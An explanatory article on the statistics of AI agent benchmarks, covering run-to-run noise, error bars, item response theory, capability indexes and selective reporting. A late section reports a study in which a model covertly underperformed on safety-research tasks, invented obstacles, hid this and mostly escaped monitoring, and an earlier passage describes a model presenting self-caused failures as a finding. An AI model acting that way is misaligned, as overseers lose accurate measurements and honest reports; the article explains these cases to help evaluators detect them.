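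The scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change a word, which then affects everything that follows. In one Django task, two attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

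The models in that experiment are not the newest, but more recent studies also found that results change between repeated runs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks shifted between pass, partial credit and failure from run to run. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 in runs that all started from the same state.

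Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Two runs are enough for a 5-point improvement.

### Success in at least one try and in every try

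With repeated runs, an evaluator can also report how often an agent succeeds in at least one of $k$ tries (*pass@k*) and how often it succeeds in all of them (*pass^k*). If the tries are independent and each has a probability $p$ of success, then

$$\text{at least one} = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{all} = p^k$$

A model that succeeds on 80% of tries has a $1-0.2^4 = 99.8\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a $0.8^4 = 41\%$ chance of succeeding all four times. The first figure matters to a user who can check each result and try again, and the second matters to a company that wants the same job done four times without supervision.

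These formulas apply to a single task and can be very inaccurate when applied to a benchmark's average. If a model always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, both measures stay at 80% however many tries it gets. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where every task is equally likely to be solved. Devstral 2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks per try in one harness. For five tries, the formulas would turn that average into a 99.4% chance of at least one success and a 10% chance of succeeding every time. The measured figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the model solves many tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

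The evaluator should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average them. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from those $m$ include at least one success, or consist only of successes, is

$$\text{at least one} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{all} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $m$. If eight of ten runs succeed, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, which gives 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fourth power would give 41%, but that method overestimates on average when the number of runs is small.

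### Where the error bar comes from

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that its builders could have chosen, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. To estimate how different, count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. If a model solves a share $p$ of all such tasks, a single result is $1-p$ above the average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. The average squared distance, or variance, is

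$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

For the average of $n$ independent tasks, the variance is $n$ times smaller. Its square root is the *standard error*:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. A score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a standard error of 4.3 points, so its margin is about ±8 points. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of about ±3.5 points. A builder needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

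In early September 2026, four developers announced DeepSWE scores within a week: 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the set-ups differed, so these were not results of one controlled experiment. Even with identical set-ups, the 1.7-point gap between the first and third scores would be only about two tasks.

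### Why repeats can't replace tasks

Running the same 113 tasks again reduces the noise between runs, but it adds no new tasks. Suppose $B$ is the variance in difficulty between tasks, measured by how often the model solves each one, and $W$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. With $r$ runs of $n$ tasks,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/r}{n}}$$

With a single run, $B + W$ equals $p(1-p)$, so this is the earlier formula. More runs shrink only $W/r$.

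For example, Devstral 2's scores on 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, so $W$ is about $500 \times 0.011^2 = 0.06$. The total variance is $0.635 \times 0.365 = 0.23$, so only about a quarter of it comes from differences between runs. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin only from ±4.2 points to ±3.6. If the same proportion held for a score of 70% on DeepSWE, they would narrow it from ±8.4 points to ±7.3.

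*Incident-Arena* illustrates the problem on a larger scale, with 3,000 attempts on only 20 tasks. For the eight models with the same five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost rose by a factor of 2.3. If the 480 attempts at each level were independent, the margin of error on this 4.6-point gain would be about ±6 points. Fu and colleagues instead resampled the tasks, which gave an interval from −4.8 to +13.8 points. The gain could be large or nonexistent, and another thousand attempts at the same tasks would not settle which.

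Tasks from one project are not independent either. A model that knows Django well will tend to do better on all the Django tasks, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 tasks from different projects. If each project supplies $m$ tasks and the results of any two from the same project have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, or about 42 per project. If results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin at a score of 80% would grow by a factor of 1.75, from ±3.5 to ±6.1 percentage points. The projects supply unequal numbers of tasks, so an evaluator should resample whole projects instead of using this formula. DeepSWE's simple margin is wide because it has only 113 tasks, but roughly right because they come from 91 projects.

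This correction matters to readers who want to know how a model will perform on other projects. In *Incident-Arena*, 13 of the 20 tasks concern one chat application, and more effort raised the pass rate on them by 7.4 points. On the single task from an online shop, more effort lowered the pass rate by 29.2 points.

### Comparing two models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, hard tasks lower both scores, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Suppose model A solves 80% of 500 tasks and model B solves 77%. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin on the difference would be about ±5 points, so the lead of 3 points could easily be chance. But on a shared set, only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If A alone solves $b$ tasks and B alone solves $c$, then

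$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If A alone solves 30 tasks and B alone solves 15, A leads by 3 points with a margin of ±2.6, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. If the numbers are 60 and 45, the lead is still 3 points but the margin is ±4.0, so the evidence is weak. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to distinguish the two cases.

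On a small benchmark, few tasks have different outcomes between runs, which makes it hard to tell harnesses apart. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically had different outcomes on about six, so even if one harness had done better on all six, the difference would have been only barely statistically significant. On their 445 tasks, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

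Per-task results can also show that an average is misleading. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), a new harness raised the average score on 53 tasks by 19.89 points, but the median change was −1.46 and scores fell on 33 of the tasks. Five tasks accounted for 12.83 points of the average gain. The new harness might suit someone whose work resembles those five tasks, but most other users would notice no improvement.

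### Reporting the best of several settings

Developers often try several effort levels and publish the highest score, and FrontierCode's figures also use each model's best level. Choosing the highest score tends to overstate a model's performance because some of the differences between scores are due to chance. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points above the true value. A rival tested at only one setting would not have its score inflated in this way.

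Choosing the best run separately for each task has a larger effect. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, taking the best of three runs on each task raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 4.5 points, but that choice requires the answer key. Combining the same three runs without the key changed the score by only −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method, so a user without the key should expect a change of that size.

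An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on a separate set of tasks. Rerunning the best-scoring setting and publishing only the new result removes the part of the bias caused by luck between runs, though the setting may still happen to suit these particular tasks. Publishing the scores at every setting is simpler and lets buyers weigh cost against performance.

### What a published score must disclose

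| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and effort level | Fu and colleagues list both, with prices |
| Harness | Name, version, prompt and tools | Epoch AI publishes its prompt and describes each tool |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks run, reasons for leaving any out | Epoch AI uses 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, money and time | CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task |
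| Machine | Processors, guaranteed memory, the limit at which a task is stopped, network access | CAIS used 8 processors and 16 GB of memory |
| Attempts | Runs per task and rules for retries | Fu and colleagues made three runs and fixed the retry rules in advance |
| Selection | Every setting tried and how the published one was chosen | Fu and colleagues report all effort levels |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error, how it was calculated, and results for each task | Liu and Han released a table of individual attempts |
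| Rivals' scores | Who ran each model and in what set-up | Google names the sources of the scores it copied |

Omitting even a few tasks can noticeably change a benchmark score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 70% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

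Copied scores need to be reported in the same detail as new ones. Marie points out that a developer may tune the set-up for its new model and then compare the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals. The resulting table looks like a single experiment, even though the new model was tested under better conditions.

Evaluators also need to record changes to their own set-up. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

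## Why one model's scores diverge across benchmarks

The ranking of two models often changes from one test to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, but few published tests include both. The table below therefore also uses their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and for cybersecurity it uses GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2.

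Three of the results cover exactly the two current models. Artificial Analysis ran HLE-Diamond, the test of expert questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how models did on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI's staff. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) uses a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and software engineering. Franzen reports the results from Anthropic's launch chart. The Terminal-Bench figures come from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents.

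| Test | What it covers | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model | Evaluator and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | GPT-6.2 Astra: 72.2% | Fable 5.2: 80.2% | Artificial Analysis, no tools |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Research and office work | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% | Epoch AI, graded by hand |
| GDPx | 11 specialist fields | GPT-6.2 Astra: first overall | Fable 5.2: behind | SemiAnalysis |
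| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code fit to merge | GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Fable 5.2: 49.1% | Anthropic's chart, Fable at second-highest effort |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | GPT-6 Astra: 65.5% | Fable 5.2: 69.9% | Anthropic's chart |
| DeepSWE | Coding | GPT-6 Astra: 74.1% | Fable 5.1: 67.4% | Each developer, in its own set-up |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Reported by MindStudio |
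| CyScenarioBench | Long cyberattacks | GPT-6 Cyber: behind | Mythos 5.2: ahead | Anthropic's chart, but the companies used different tasks |

OpenAI's model leads in three of the eight rows, including two of the four that involve code or a command line. There are seven explanations to check for a pattern like this. The order matters because the early ones are easier to rule out and can easily be mistaken for the later ones, such as when a lucky run looks like a specialized ability.

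| Explanation | Pattern it tends to produce | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance | Small gaps in either direction | Work out the margin of error on the difference, from per-task results if possible |
| 2. Set-up | A lead that depends on who ran the test | Compare harness, effort, budget and tools, or rerun both models under the same conditions |
| 3. Grading errors | A lead that depends on how the work is graded | Read a sample of verdicts for both models |
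| 4. Contamination | A lead on old public tasks that shrinks on new or private ones | Compare scores on tasks from before and after each model's training |
| 5. Difficulty | The same model ahead everywhere, by different margins | Convert the scores to log-odds, as explained below |
| 6. Different abilities | Reversed rankings that recur on new tests of the same kind | Group the tests by what they demand |
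| 7. Conduct | Poor results on certain subjects or wordings | Count refusals, and reword the tasks without changing the work |

### Leads that may not survive a second look

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so Astra's lead of 2.1 points amounts to less than one and a half tasks and could easily be due to chance. Its lead on DeepSWE is larger, but the set-ups differed and each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. Neither result is good evidence that OpenAI's Astra is better at coding. Fable's lead on HLE-Diamond is too large to be due to chance.

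Set-up had a more visible effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. MindStudio reports that OpenAI's launch chart compares GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% using an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps, with older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio notes that the adapter may fairly reflect how the product normally works. The comparison is still flawed, because readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the adapter.

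The ranking can also depend on whether cost counts. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored nearly the same on FrontierCode 2.0. Opus costs half as much per token, but it averaged $12.82 per task, compared with $6.72 for Fable.

AA-Briefcase isolates the effect of grading because Artificial Analysis scores the same pieces of office work in two ways. Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus is slightly ahead when a judge compares the models' work directly, with a rating of 1,800 to Fable's 1,785. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, the judge would prefer Opus in about 52% of comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus also leads on GDPval-AA, where a judge again assesses the finished work. The judges may be noticing quality that the written requirements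 miss, much as METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. They may also just like Opus's style, and people would have to grade a sample to find out.

A verifier's wrong verdicts can also change how models rank, if its error rates differ between models. There is often too little published information to rule this out. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a round of reviews, Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not judge four others for lack of information.

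Contamination is hard to rule out for HLE-Diamond, the newest version of a test whose questions have been public since 2025. Either model may have memorised answers to any reused questions. If Fable kept its lead on newly written questions, memorisation could not explain the lead.

### Ability minus difficulty

A model can lead by 4 points on one test and 11 on another without being any better at the second kind of work. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for examinations, explains how. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$ on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

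$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 2.5:

| Difficulty of the tasks | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 92% | 4 |
| 2.25 | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| 3 | 27% | 38% | 11 |
| 6 | 2% | 3% | 1 |

The score gap is widest when the models solve about half of the tasks, and it nearly disappears when the tasks are very easy or very hard. B's advantage in ability is 0.5 in every row, although a reader who saw only the top and third rows might conclude that B is especially good at hard problems.

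Subtracting one model's *log-odds* from the other's, where a score $p$ has log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers that constant advantage from published scores. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 4.4 points on FrontierSWE v2. In log-odds the leads are 0.25 and 0.20, so the two results agree more closely than they do in percentage points. This is an approximation, because real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks and FrontierCode's score is not a simple pass rate.

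The same calculation shows that higher difficulty can't fully explain the change in scores between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 44.2%, a difference of 0.42 in log-odds. On version 2.0, Opus fell to 45.5%. If the new tasks had simply been harder by the same amount for every model, Kimi would have scored about 35%, but it scored 17.7%. Version 2.0 may therefore test something that version 1.1 hardly tested, such as thoroughness. Alternatively, version 1.1 may have had many tasks that nearly all the models solved or nearly all failed, which would have hidden an existing difference. Per-task results would distinguish between these explanations.

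Difficulty can't reverse the ranking of two models. At every difficulty, model B is more likely than model A to solve a task, so it has the higher expected score on every mixture of tasks. If A scores higher on a fair test under equal conditions, either the result is due to chance or the test also measures a second ability.

Suppose model A has an ability of 3 in mathematics and 1 in judging what a client wants, while model B has 2 in both. One test depends 80% on mathematics and 20% on judgement, which gives A a combined ability of 2.6 and B one of 2. On tasks of difficulty 2, A then solves 65% and B solves 50%. If a second test reverses those weights, A's combined ability falls to 1.4, so it solves 35% of such tasks while B still solves 50%. An index that weighted the two abilities equally would give both models a 2.

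Examiners also use item response theory to find bad questions. If strong candidates fail a question more often than weak ones, it probably has a wrong answer key or misleading wording. A benchmark builder with per-task results for many models can find suspect tasks the same way and have a person check those before the rest.

### Separating the model from its harness

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the theory to coding agents. They split an agent's ability into one number for the model, $\theta_m$, and one for the harness (or scaffold), $\theta_s$:

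$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta)}}$$

By this formula, a model with an ability of 2 in a harness that adds 0.8 will outscore a model with an ability of 2.5 in a harness that adds nothing. Two leaderboards can therefore rank the same models differently just because they use different harnesses. Separating model ability from the harness's effect also makes it possible to combine leaderboards that share few agents, as long as the same models and harnesses appear in various pairings.

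Ge and colleagues used results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. They also trained a predictor to estimate a task's difficulty from its description, code, reference solution and tests, so that benchmark builders can judge a new task before any agent has tried it. This could save money, since they put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

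To test the method, they left out one benchmark, fitted the formula to the other three and predicted which agents would solve each of its tasks. They did this for SWE-bench Pro and GSO, and their predictions beat a baseline that used only each model's average success rate. This is evidence that ability measured on some coding benchmarks carries over to others. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it treats all tasks as equally hard, so the result does not rule out a second coding ability.

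Adding the two numbers also assumes that a harness helps every model equally. Liu and Han's experiments suggest otherwise, since OpenCode did well with one model and badly with another. The formula is therefore more useful for roughly comparing leaderboards than for choosing a harness for a particular model.

### How much a single number explains

Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each model's general capability from its results on many benchmarks, adjusting for their difficulty. This places models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

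A single index works well for comparing models with very different overall ability. Claude 2 has an index of about 120, and Fable 5.2 would probably beat it on almost any coding or reasoning test. Such large differences may explain why Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different abilities often rank models similarly.

Among the leading models, the differences between fields are as large as the differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for the two fields:

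| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Mathematics | 170 (a record) | – |

The best score on the general index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the field indexes are on the same scale, Astra's 6-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress.

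Gaps of two or three points may be noise. In Epoch AI's data from the summer of 2026, Fable 5 had an index of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the intervals for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost the same. An index for one field uses fewer benchmarks, so it should be less certain. However, comparing two models' intervals can overstate the doubt about which model is more capable, because some of the uncertainty concerns the benchmarks and affects both models alike. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November and can now estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%.

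GDPx provides some independent evidence of a weakness in software engineering. Kan and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and also found it the best model overall but bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or only about 19 per field, so the score for any one field is very imprecise. But a weakness found by two evaluators, in two successive versions of the model, is less likely to be due to chance. OpenAI's better DeepSWE score is only weak evidence against this, since the set-ups differed and DeepSWE, unlike FrontierCode, doesn't grade code quality.

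General indexes can also disagree. Improvado, which sells marketing software, compared three rankings of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had them tied at 53, LMArena's ranking of agents put Fable first but with overlapping margins of error, and Epoch AI put Astra first. Each index averages different tests, and the choice of tests is partly a judgement about which work matters. For example, Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they wanted only fields where the best models would be most valuable.

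### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI's study of its own work shows how much an index can miss. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

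A score of 100% is the level at which Epoch AI would hand a task over, and a person would have had to reject or revise every result, so the 65% score does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow and still produced a cluttered chart.

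The average also leaves out work that AI already does. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing such tasks, scores can stay low while models do a growing share of the real work.

In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points over its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored no higher than its predecessor.

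Item response theory gives models of equal ability the same expected score on every task, so difficulty can't explain a gap between them. Some of the gap could be due to chance. If there were again about 11 tasks, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two models across tasks were 20 points, the margin of error on the average difference would be about ±13 points, and the 17-point gap would be fairly convincing. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be ±20 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

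A second ability, judgement, seems the most likely main cause. Hong and colleagues had already found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that require judgement. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks because these are easier to grade, so an index built from benchmarks gives judgement too little weight. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. That is one blogger's reading of users' reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

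Mowshowitz adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. Hong's study found that models preferred their own output over better work by people. If Epoch AI had used models as judges to save money, it might have missed much of the gap.

### When a model holds back

All of these explanations assume that the model tries its best, but sometimes it refuses a task or does it badly on purpose. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so any real difference between their scores must come from the safeguards and not from ability. R&D World (2026) collected the results:

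| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% |

The safeguards barely affected performance on ordinary programming or computer use. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, so refusals may explain the 3.7-point gap there, but the gap is only about three of 89 tasks and could also be chance. Counting the refusals in the transcripts would show whether they caused it.

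On purely offensive tests, safeguards can determine the whole result. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI said at launch that the public version would refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. A customer who ran the same benchmark on that version would mostly measure refusals.

Covert underperformance is harder to detect than an open refusal, which is visible in the transcript. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one case. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during AI safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing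 worse work.

Because the tasks were matched, difficulty and ability are unlikely to explain the gap. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which also suggests that the safety versions were not inherently harder. Astra's score dropped by 0.54 in log-odds, slightly more than the difference between the two models in the worked example. Changing the stated purpose therefore had about the same effect as replacing the model with a noticeably weaker one.

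OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says openly refusing them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

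Astra would have seemed bad at this kind of research from its pass rates alone. Evaluators who suspect a similar problem can use OpenAI's method, which is to write two versions of a task with the same code and tests but different stated purposes, run both many times, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, at least one understates what the model can do.

### Which scores reach the reader

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models each lead on about 15 of 30 benchmarks, by chance or because of their particular strengths. If each developer publishes only the benchmarks its own model won, both can report accurate scores that show their model ahead on every published benchmark.

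In Anthropic's launch chart for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Franzen counted 15 lines of scores, and one of the two Claude models led on 13 of them. Anthropic chose the tests, and the count uses the better score from two versions of the same underlying model. Several lines had no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it could not lead on those. Of the other two lines, Carbon led on a test of business automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Opus 5.5 led on the head-to-head ranking on AA-Briefcase.

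None of this shows that Anthropic hid bad results. Carbon was still in limited release, which may explain the blanks, and Anthropic published two results in which its new models lost. Epoch AI's index, which Anthropic does not control, put Fable 5.2 five points above GPT-6 Astra, so Fable's lead over that model was probably real. But "13 of 15" greatly overstates how dominant Fable was, and the comparison was out of date within weeks, when GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable on the index.

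To detect selective reporting, a reader can check which benchmarks from the developer's previous announcement are missing from the new one. The developer will have dropped some for good reasons, such as saturation or known flaws, and should say so. The reader can then look up the missing tests on an independent evaluator's site. If the new model does clearly worse on those than on the tests its developer published, the announcement is a poor guide to its general ability.
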